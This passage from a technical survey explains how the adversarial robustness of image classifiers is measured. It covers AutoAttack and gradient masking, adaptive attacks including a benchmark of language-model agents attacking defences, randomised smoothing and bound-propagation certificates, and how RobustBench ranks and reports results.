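The right-hand side is the score under the single most successful attack. It can be higher than the left-hand side because two attacks may fool the network on different images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already recommended taking the worst result for each image.

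AutoAttack saves time by running each attack only on the images still classified correctly after the earlier attacks, as Croce and colleagues describe. Skipping the other images doesn't change the score, because once an attack succeeds on an image, that image's minimum in the formula is 0 whatever the remaining attacks do.

Different networks resist different attacks, as five of the CIFAR-10 defences that Croce and Hein tested show:

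| Network | Standard | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Kim and Wang | 91.51% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
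| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

For Kim and Wang's network, the combined score is 1.19 points below the score under FAB, the best single attack, because at least one of the other attacks succeeded on 119 images where FAB failed. Pang and colleagues' network appears almost completely robust when the attack uses the cross-entropy loss, but it misclassifies every image when the attack uses the DLR loss.

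For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the study at a budget of 8/255, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR alone comes within 0.24 points of the full AutoAttack score. The other three attacks matter more for defences that obstruct PGD, and an evaluator can't know in advance which defences those are.

### Gradient masking and the k-winners-take-all defence

Gradient masking means that a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without making the network more robust. The harmful perturbations still exist, but following the slope of the loss no longer leads to them. This can happen when very large scores flatten the loss, when a processing step such as rounding the colour values has no useful gradient, or when the network's scores jump abruptly as the image changes.

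Xiao and colleagues' defence, k-winners-take-all, is of the last kind. Each layer keeps only its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, which makes the scores jump. The gradient describes the slope only up to the next jump, so it is a poor guide to the scores a whole step away.

Xiao and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. FAB, which depends on a smooth decision boundary, did not fool the network on any image. The two Auto-PGD attacks reduced robust accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

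Even that figure was far too high. Square Attack is a random search, so it may succeed from one random start and fail from another. When Croce and colleagues ran it with 30 restarts instead of one, the robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. Croce and Hein had earlier reached 8.0% on 500 images with ten restarts and twice as many tries in each. More searching might have lowered both figures further.

A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows, so a good white-box attack should not do worse. If it does, something is probably wrong with the gradients. Croce and colleagues automated this check. AutoAttack prints a warning if the black-box Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have run, which is more than 20 images on the CIFAR-10 test set. When they published the leaderboard paper, the k-winners-take-all network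 was the only flagged entry.

The flag is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove masking. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where the usual budget is much larger, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on eight of the nine networks that Croce and Hein tested, including the one by Mądry and colleagues. The absence of a flag does not rule out masking either, since a defence may also obstruct Square Attack.

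Other signs of an unreliable attack can be found without a black-box attack. In the table of nine scores above, a very large step size worked better than small ones, and changing the loss shifted the score by more than 25 points. Another check is to remove the perturbation budget. An attack with no limit can always cause an error, so any image still classified correctly points to a fault in the attack or to misleading gradients.

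### How far published scores fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers, and got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than an evaluation that had used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. The study tested defences with random components separately, because they need attacks that average over the randomness.

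Some of the papers had tested only a subset of the images, which may explain part of the smaller differences but could hardly explain a drop of 30 points. The drops also changed which defences looked best. Wang and Zhang had reported 66.9% for the network in the table of nine scores, well above anything reported for Mądry and colleagues' older network. Under AutoAttack, Wang and Zhang's network scores 26.93%, compared with 44.04% for the older one.

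Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. It seems to miss little on ordinary adversarially trained networks. MultiTargeted, another strong attack, lowered the scores of the three CIFAR-10 networks that led RobustBench in 2021 by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. AutoAttack can miss more on unusual designs, as when a purpose-built attack lowered the score of the 75.28% model described earlier by 2.18 points.

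### Attacks made for one defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. Any later change to the defence requires a new adaptive attack. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to a final check on test data, which is informative only if nobody adjusts the model afterwards.

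By 2020, many papers on defences included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, which came from leading conferences and whose creators had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked against every defence. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the specific defence.

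This conclusion is compatible with AutoAttack, although AutoAttack is meant to remove tuning, if AutoAttack is treated as a first test. A defence that fails it is weak, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack that hasn't been tried. The creators of a defence are also poorly placed to find that attack, because finding it would undermine their own result.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could take over this work. They narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 51 defence implementations that they could still run. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to make the code easy to follow. A language model agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images within the budget. It succeeded if the defence's accuracy on the altered images fell below half of its standard accuracy.

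The agent had to work in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful model on the 51 real defences, got 31 of them to run in a usable form, obtained gradients through 22, made a single FGSM step work on 13 and completed a PGD attack on 11, or 21%. Most of the failures therefore came before any actual attack, in getting the research code to run and obtaining gradients. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right remedy. Carlini and colleagues name masked and obfuscated gradients as the most common reason for wrong claims of robustness.

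Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course defences, which had easier code, but only 13% of the real ones. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow. These results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what current models could do, because much of the difficulty lay in ordinary programming, at which language models have improved greatly. An agent that does well on this test would weaken the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, and would let researchers test a defence thoroughly before they publish it.

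### Comparing the attacks themselves

New attacks, like new defences, often look better in their own papers than elsewhere. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers commonly test new attacks on only two public defences, TRADES and the one by Mądry and colleagues. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the best and second-best known attacks differed by 0.03 points, so a new record there may reflect tuning to that network.

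*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under equal conditions, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, it took the smallest adversarial perturbation that any attack found and measured how close each attack came to it, averaged over several networks. A score of 100% would mean that an attack matched the best known result on every image.

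In the l-infinity tests on CIFAR-10, the targeted and untargeted versions of Auto-PGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. These results support using Auto-PGD as AutoAttack's main component. They also support combining several attacks, since none reached 100%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

An attack's code mattered as much as its method. On CIFAR-10 with the l1 norm, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original implementation and about 26% in the library ART. The ART version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet with the l-infinity norm, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original used the cross-entropy loss and the other version used the DLR loss. They also found programming errors, some of which made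 attacks crash. Reproducing a score therefore requires knowing the library and its settings as well as the name of the attack.

### What AutoAttack misses and what it costs

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the worst case. They instead built sets of attacks that search for the smallest harmful perturbation on each image, and chose the mix based on its results on 17 networks. They then compared this mix with AutoAttack on 13 other networks, using 1,000 images per network.

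At the usual l-infinity budgets, AutoAttack's scores were on average 0.2 points lower, and therefore more accurate, than those of the new sets. AutoAttack also used fewer passes per image, at most about 6,700 compared with 12,000. However, the new sets give the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, while AutoAttack gives only one point on it.

In the l2 norm, the new sets gave robust accuracies 1.5 points lower on average, so AutoAttack had overestimated robustness. Most of the gap comes from ImageNet networks trained against l-infinity perturbations, one of which fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. On the four CIFAR-10 networks in the study trained against l2 perturbations alone, the two methods agree to within 0.1 points. RobustBench lists networks under the kind of perturbation they were trained against, so its l2 scores are probably less affected than the average suggests.

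The new sets share the weakness that Scionis and colleagues criticise, because a stronger attack could still beat the best result from the pool. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, which Scionis and colleagues acknowledge can't fairly test defences that mask gradients. If the k-winners-take-all network had faced only those attacks, it might have kept much of its reputation for robustness.

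Their figures also show that AutoAttack needs more computation for more robust networks, since it runs each attack only on images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified. A network with 0% robust accuracy takes fewer than 200 passes per image on average. One with 77.1% takes 7,566, almost 40 times as many, because most of its images go through all four attacks. Between these two, the number of passes rises almost in a straight line with robust accuracy.

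Researchers are tempted to take shortcuts because the evaluation takes so much computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tests only a quarter of the CIFAR images. The paper justifies the first two changes by arguing that FAB is much weaker on its models and that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed within a few steps. FAB is not weak against all robust networks, however. In Croce and Hein's results, it did as well as Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on the network of Mądry and colleagues, and it was the strongest of the four attacks on Kim and Wang's. Researchers have also proposed new attacks, such as the Minimum-Margin Attack, which *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) cites as a way to get reliable estimates with much less computation.

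Leaving out an attack can only raise the robust accuracy measured on a given set of images, and using fewer steps will usually raise it too, so both shortcuts can make the defence look stronger than it is. Testing fewer images can raise or lower the score.

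## Certified accuracy: a guaranteed lower bound

A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer for an image, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Many certification methods produce a certified radius $R_i$ for each image $x_i$, which is the perturbation size up to which the proof holds. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least $r$:

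$$\text{certified accuracy}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer for } x_i \text{ is correct and } R_i \ge r\big].$$

If a perturbation within the budget changes what the image shows, a certificate for the original label guarantees that the classifier misclassifies the altered image.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network's layers at all. They turn any network $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, whose answer is the class that $f$ most often gives to noisy copies of the image:

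$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\nu) = c\big], \qquad \nu \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\nu$ is Gaussian noise, drawn separately for every colour value, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them by sampling:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image and run them through the network. The most frequent answer is the candidate class.
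2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many of them the network assigns to the candidate class. Reusing the first 100 would favour a class that had done well in them by luck.
3. From this count, compute a cautious lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the true probability of the candidate class.
4. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, return the class and a certified radius. Otherwise abstain, in which case the image counts as not certified.

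The bound in step 3 is the lower end of a one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, had used in an earlier version of the method. If the network gave the candidate class to $m$ of the $n$ copies, the bound is the value that solves

$$\Pr\big[\text{Binomial}(n, \underline{p}) \ge m\big] = \alpha,$$

where Cohen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001. If the true probability were below $\underline{p}$, a count of $m$ or more would come up less than once in 1,000 tries. The certified l2 radius is then

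$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}).$$

The inverse normal function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5 and about 2 for 0.977.

The formula follows from a worst case. Perturbing the image by $\delta$ shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. This lowers the probability of the candidate class most when a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ separates the copies that the network assigns to that class from the rest. Even then, the probability falls only to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$, which is above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is smaller than $R$. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the class probabilities alone. The formula of Li and colleagues gave a smaller radius for the same network and noise, so part of the rise in certified accuracy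 since then came from better mathematics rather than better networks.

### One image, worked through

Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.25 and that the network classifies 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 frog as "frog". The observed share is 0.990, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is about 0.989. Applying the inverse normal function to this bound gives 2.29, so the certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.29 \approx 0.57$. The image therefore counts as certified at RobustBench's l2 budget of 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5 shifts the noisy copies by two standard deviations, and in the worst case about 61% of them would still be classified as "frog".

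With 97,000 matching answers, the bound would be about 0.968 and the radius 0.46, so the same image would not count toward certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. At this noise level, a radius of 0.5 requires a bound of about 0.977.

The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100,000 answers agree, the bound is $0.001^{1/100{,}000}$, or about 0.99993, and the radius is $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 here. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the same procedure and noise level on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies, so its largest possible radius is 0.80.

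Because of the sampling, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. On 10,000 test images, at most about ten certificates would be false on average, or 0.1 points of certified accuracy. This hardly matters for a benchmark score, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider the risk unacceptable in security-critical uses that need an absolute guarantee. The smoothed classifier also has to sample noisy copies for every prediction, and it abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, the classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies per image and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain more often by pushing the vote towards a tie, even within the certified radius.

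### Choosing the noise level

More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues report these ImageNet results, each at the noise level that worked best for the radius:

| l2 radius | Noise level σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

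The rows in the last column come from three classifiers, so they can't be read as the results of one. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows that the best noise level varies widely from image to image, and uses a second smoothed model to choose it. The certificate remains valid if the chosen level is the same everywhere within the certified radius, so the second model needs its own certificate, and the final certified radius is the smaller of the two. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the paper reports a relative improvement of 15.6% over earlier methods that adapt the noise to the image, using about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

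The standard accuracy of a smoothed classifier can also be measured in two ways. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) reports 60.7% on ImageNet at a noise level of 0.5 when counting every image whose most common answer is correct, but 57.2% when also requiring the lower bound on that answer's probability to exceed one half. With 1,000 classes, the correct class can win clearly with 45% of the noisy copies and still get no certificate. The paper's main tables list the stricter figure as standard accuracy.

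### Bound propagation for l-infinity budgets

Smoothing is poorly suited to l-infinity budgets. To cover 8/255 on a CIFAR image, the l2 radius must be at least 1.74, and at a noise level of 0.25 even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.95. The usual alternative is a deterministic method such as interval bound propagation, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) use in training in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The method replaces every colour value with the range it can take under attack, such as 112 to 128 for a value of 120, then computes the range of each unit's output layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the image is certified. This requires no sampling, and only rounding errors could make the certificate false. The ranges are usually too wide, because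 the method treats values that move together as if they moved independently. If $a$ lies between 0 and 1, for example, it puts $a - a$ between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. The excess grows with depth, so researchers train networks specifically to keep the ranges narrow. For the final measurement, they use tighter bounds and split difficult cases into smaller ones, which can settle any image in principle. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that hard cases still often take more computation than is practical.

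Deterministic certificates also exist for l2 budgets. A Lipschitz network has a known limit $K$ on how much its output can change per unit of l2 distance. If the sign of a single score decides between two classes, a score of $s$ certifies a radius of $|s|/K$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes a single pass through the network, compared with 100,000 passes for smoothing.

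### Certified scores beside attack scores

Melis and colleagues measured both bounds on the same CIFAR-10 networks. They trained a "teacher" network adversarially, then trained a "student" with the same architecture to imitate it while keeping its own intervals narrow. The table also includes SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz network from their comparison, and the RobustBench model from the earlier count of 10,000 images.

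| Network | l-infinity budget | Standard | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| RobustBench model | 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | – |

The student's true robust accuracy at 8/255 lies between 35.84% and 36.69%. The gap comes from 85 of the 10,000 images, which were neither successfully attacked nor proven robust.

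The teacher's gap of 42 points has a different cause. The entry "about 0%" means that the verification software certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds, and ten images are too few to show that it would fail on all the others. AutoAttack also tends to miss little on ordinary adversarially trained networks, so the teacher's true robust accuracy is probably much closer to 42% than to zero. A wide gap can therefore come from a weak proof as well as a weak attack, and the two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which.

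SortNet's 40.39% and the RobustBench model's 75.28% belong to different networks, so the gap between them is not a range of uncertainty. It mostly reflects the accuracy researchers give up to make a network's robustness provable. SortNet labels only 54.84% of the unaltered images correctly, and its certified accuracy cannot exceed that. However, the RobustBench model's score is not proven, and a stronger attack has already lowered it to 73.10%.

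Small differences between certified scores also call for caution. Apart from SortNet, the other networks that Melis and colleagues compare at 8/255 have certified accuracies between 35.25% and 35.84%, but their standard accuracies range from 48.51% to 55.13%. Each training method has settings that trade one accuracy against the other, so Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare methods across the whole range of trade-offs instead of at one chosen setting. In their own comparison, recent progress looked smaller than the original papers had suggested, especially at larger budgets.

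For l2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues' largest network reaches 92.7% standard accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). RobustBench's attacks use a larger radius, 0.5. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so the network's certified accuracy at 0.5 is at most 55.8%, but the exact figure is unknown.

On ImageNet, their best network certifies 22.4% of images at an l2 radius of 1, with a standard accuracy of 41.0%. The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison certified 14.2%. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier certified 37% at the same radius in 2019, but each certificate had a small chance of being wrong, and the test used only 500 images. These figures are not comparable with RobustBench's ImageNet scores, which use an l-infinity budget of 4/255. At 224 by 224 pixels, an l2 ball needs a radius of about 6.1 to contain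 every change that budget allows, while smoothing with a noise level of 1.0 and 100,000 noisy copies per image can certify a radius of at most 3.8.

### Certifying 200 or 500 images

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for one ImageNet image. At that speed, the CIFAR-10 test set would take about 42 hours and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 64 days. Most studies of smoothing therefore use at most 1,000 images, according to Hu and colleagues. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, uses every 200th ImageNet validation image, 250 in all, which can cover no more than a quarter of the 1,000 classes.

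Even the original paper is unclear on this point. It says that Cohen and colleagues certified the full CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images, but Lyu and colleagues found that the released code used 500 images for CIFAR-10 as well. Their own main CIFAR-10 experiments used only 200. When their baseline results came out lower than those of Cohen and colleagues, they repeated the measurement on 500 images and on all 10,000. For ordinary smoothing with their own training settings, they obtained these accuracies at radius 0, averaged over three training runs:

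| Noise level σ | 200 images | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 79.0% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| 0.25 | 70.6% | 75.6% | 77.2% |
| 0.5 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 66.1% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 49.1% | 50.0% |

Lyu and colleagues concluded that their 200 images were about two points harder than both the 500 images and the full test set. Averaged across all three methods and four noise levels they tested, accuracy on the 200 images was 2.3 points lower than on the 500 and 3.4 points lower than on the full set. Repeating the training does not reveal this difference, because every run is evaluated on the same 200 images. At a noise level of 0.25, the three runs had a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, although their average was 6.6 points below the full-set result.

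Testing two methods on the same images removes much of the shift, but their ranking can still change when more images are tested. At a noise level of 0.12, ordinary smoothing beat the adaptive method of Lyu and colleagues by 79.0% to 78.5% on the 200 images. On all 10,000, the adaptive method led by 83.4% to 82.7%.

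## How results are reported and how RobustBench ranks them

RobustBench gives each network one row in a table. When Croce and colleagues published their description of the leaderboard, the first row for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 belonged to a network by Rebuffi and colleagues. RobustBench now ranks it eleventh, with the same entries:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 92.23% |
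| AutoAttack robust accuracy | 66.58% |
| Best known robust accuracy | 66.56% |
| AutoAttack evaluation potentially unreliable | no |
| Extra data | yes |
| Architecture | WideResNet-70-16 |
| Venue | preprint, March 2021 |

RobustBench sorts its table by the best-known column, which holds the lowest robust accuracy from any evaluation it has recorded. Every attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so the lowest figure is the closest to the true value and the best one to quote. For Rebuffi and colleagues' model, the best-known figure is lower than the AutoAttack figure by two of the 10,000 test images, because their own evaluation combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted.

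The reliability column shows whether AutoAttack printed its warning about Square Attack. It reads "unknown" for 32 of the 99 rows, probably because those evaluations were run before the warning was added. The architecture entry describes a WideResNet, a common type of image network, with 70 layers and 16 times the basic width.

Small notes under the titles contain some of the most important information. Some show that seven CIFAR-10 entries use a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. Others mark networks that were compressed or trained with an unusually fast method, and entries that combine several networks.

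### Network size and training data

Two rows can differ by many points even if the training method is nearly the same. Gowal and colleagues, for example, have several networks on the leaderboard from papers of 2020 and 2021:

| Network | Additional training images | Standard | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| 2020, WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.88% |
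| 2021, PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 87.35% | 58.63% |
| 2021, WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million synthetic | 87.50% | 63.44% |
| 2021, WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.11% |

Adding more real images without changing the architecture raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points and standard accuracy by 5.8. Moving from the smallest network to the largest on the same data raised robust accuracy by 7.5 points but standard accuracy by only 1.4. So when a paper introduces a new training method together with a bigger network or more data, readers can't attribute the whole improvement to the method.

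The extra-data column generally doesn't count synthetic images, which researchers make with an image generator. It has a cross, meaning no extra data, for 22 CIFAR-10 networks whose notes mention synthetic training images. One of these is the current leader, by Bartoldson and colleagues, which used 300 million. One reason may be that a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 brings in no new photographs. The marking is inconsistent, though, because a modified copy of the leader's trained network has a tick.

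A fairer way to measure progress in training methods is to hold both architecture and data fixed. Among the WideResNet-34-10 networks that RobustBench lists as trained without extra real or synthetic data, robust accuracy rose from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 53.08% for TRADES in 2019 and 58.04% for a network published in 2022. The two such networks published in 2024 score 57.30% and 57.09%. The best score in the whole table rose from 44.04% to 73.71%, so the improvement on this architecture is less than half of the total. This comparison is still imperfect because networks with the same name can differ in such things as training time and how the researchers cropped or recoloured the training images.

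### Which checkpoint a paper reports

Training a network produces a series of checkpoints, copies of its parameters saved at different times. The last checkpoint is usually about as good as any in ordinary training, but often not in adversarial training. Robust accuracy on the test images typically peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. The best and last checkpoints of one run can differ by several points of robust accuracy, so comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last may not show which method is better.

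The usual remedy is to stop early, but researchers need some images to decide when. If they use the test images, the winning checkpoint's score is biased upwards. Let $\hat a_t$ be the measured robust accuracy of checkpoint $t$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_t \hat a_t\big] \;\ge\; \max_t\, \mathbb{E}\big[\hat a_t\big],$$

because the maximum picks out whichever checkpoint happened to do well on those particular images. Suppose that ten checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 60% and that their measurement errors on 10,000 images are independent. The best of the ten would then score about 60.75% on average. Real checkpoints from one run mostly fail on the same images, so the bias is usually smaller, but it grows if the researchers test on fewer images or also choose other training settings this way. Setting aside some training images for the choice avoids the problem.

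RobustBench can't correct for this kind of selection, because it evaluates models on the same CIFAR test images. Readers can't check for it in the table either. According to Croce and colleagues, each entry's record has fields for the architecture, the budget, additional data and the accuracy that the paper reported, but none for how the researchers chose the checkpoint. Their example is the record for Rice, Wong and Kolter's own network, which lists a reported robust accuracy of 58% and an AutoAttack score of 53.42%.

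### What the leaderboard admits

Croce and colleagues drew on earlier attempts to compare defences when they designed RobustBench. Two competitions, in 2017 and 2018, had fixed end dates, so they captured only the best defences at the time. The website RobustML collected claims of robustness and relied on volunteers to attack them, which happened too rarely. DEEPSEC, a large test of many attacks against many defences, averaged over the attacks instead of taking the worst result. Croce and colleagues chose to run the same strong set of attacks on every network. This works only for networks that those attacks can handle, so they set three conditions for entry.

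A network's gradients with respect to the image must generally be non-zero. This excludes, for example, defences that mask their gradients by rounding colour values. Black-box attacks still work on these defences but tend to be weaker. An attacker can also use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence unchanged but replaces the gradient-masking step with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. But the attacker has to choose a suitable substitute for each defence, so Croce and colleagues consider BPDA hard to standardise. They also knew of no defence that relied only on zero gradients and achieved competitive robustness.

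The network must also give the same output whenever it receives the same image. If it makes random choices, a gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. Attackers commonly average over many runs, but this is not always enough. Robust accuracy also needs a new definition for such networks, because the same altered image may fool the network on one run and not on another. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can help, for instance in certificates such as randomised smoothing.

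The last condition excludes networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. One such defence, Defense-GAN, searches the pictures an image generator can produce for the one most similar to the input, and classifies that picture instead. To get a gradient, an attacker would have to trace the effect of each colour value through the whole search, which is very difficult or takes enormous computation. Attacks on these defences usually need a loss designed by hand.

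Croce and colleagues concede that the conditions may bias the leaderboard and the field, and that this "discourages research in certain directions". They preferred reliable scores for fewer kinds of defence to unreliable scores for all kinds, and promised to relax the conditions once there was a dependable standard test for the excluded kinds. The conditions allow deterministic networks with certificates, such as the small one with 32.24% provable robust accuracy.

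The choice is defensible, because if the scores weren't comparable, the top defence on the leaderboard would be whichever was hardest to attack. But it also means that RobustBench ranks only the kinds of defences AutoAttack was built to test. A purification defence with a higher published score may be missing because it breaks the rules, so its absence isn't evidence that it is weaker.

### From submission to entry

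Researchers submit a network by filling in a form on the project's code-hosting site. They must give the maintainers the trained network and a public paper or preprint that describes the method. Croce and colleagues then run the evaluation themselves instead of copying the paper's figures. Researchers who don't want to publish their network can e-mail it privately, and it then appears in the table but not in the public collection.

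RobustBench may also temporarily list a network that its creators have not shared, if they have run AutoAttack themselves. It marks such an entry as *unverified* and may remove it if they never share the network. AutoAttack does not check the network's code, so a preprocessing error or a wrong budget would produce a believable score, and nobody else could find the mistake without the network.

Anyone can also submit a stronger attack on an entry already in the table. According to RobustBench, Melamed and colleagues' attack MALT lowered the measured robust accuracy of the top CIFAR-100 network from 42.67% to 42.66% in 2024, a difference of one image. It also lowered the figure for a smaller network trained with the same method from 38.83% to 38.77%.

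The public collection, called the Model Zoo, lets researchers load a robust network with two lines of code. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Croce and colleagues list 76 networks in the collection and 99 rows on the leaderboard. Researchers used to rely on two networks to test new attacks, and the collection has made it much easier to test on more. However, it lacks some of the more unusual defences, including k-winners-take-all, on which AutoAttack failed badly. A new attack that does well on the collection has therefore been shown to work mostly on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

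Croce and colleagues also used the collection to study aspects of robust networks that a single accuracy percentage for the whole test set doesn't show. Most of the l-infinity networks were underconfident, meaning they gave their answers lower probabilities than their accuracy justified. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. Robust accuracy also varied widely between classes and was especially low for deer under l-infinity attacks.

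### The ImageNet subset and repeated runs

RobustBench attacks all 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Attacking all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take too much computation, so Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 at random, an average of five per class, and published the list. RobustBench uses these same 5,000 images to measure both the standard and robust accuracy of every ImageNet network, so every ImageNet score on the leaderboard is a multiple of 0.02 percentage points.

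Even with a fixed set of images, different versions of the software libraries changed the standard accuracy of the same ImageNet network by up to 0.16 points, or eight images. Croce and colleagues suspect this is because the versions resize photographs slightly differently, and they now prescribe particular ones.

AutoAttack itself is partly random, because its gradient-based attacks start from random points and Square Attack picks random patches. To see how much this matters, Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation of four networks with four random seeds each, using one V100 graphics processor:

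| Leaderboard | Network | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation | Hours per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.82% | 0.016 points | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.80% | 0.000 points | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | WideResNet-34-10 | 28.84% | 0.018 points | 6.6 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | ResNet-18 | 25.31% | 0.010 points | 1.6 |

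The largest standard deviation, 0.018 points, is equivalent to fewer than two images in 10,000. The ImageNet run was the shortest because it used half as many images and a small network that was easy to fool. It would have taken about 16 hours on all 50,000 images, and the networks at the top of the ImageNet table are far larger and more robust.

These tiny deviations reflect only the randomness of the attack. They don't include the variation from retraining the network or the sampling error from the choice of test images, which is much larger. They also don't show whether the attack fails systematically, because an attack that misses the same harmful perturbations on every run gives the same wrong score.

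### How the top score rose to 75.28%

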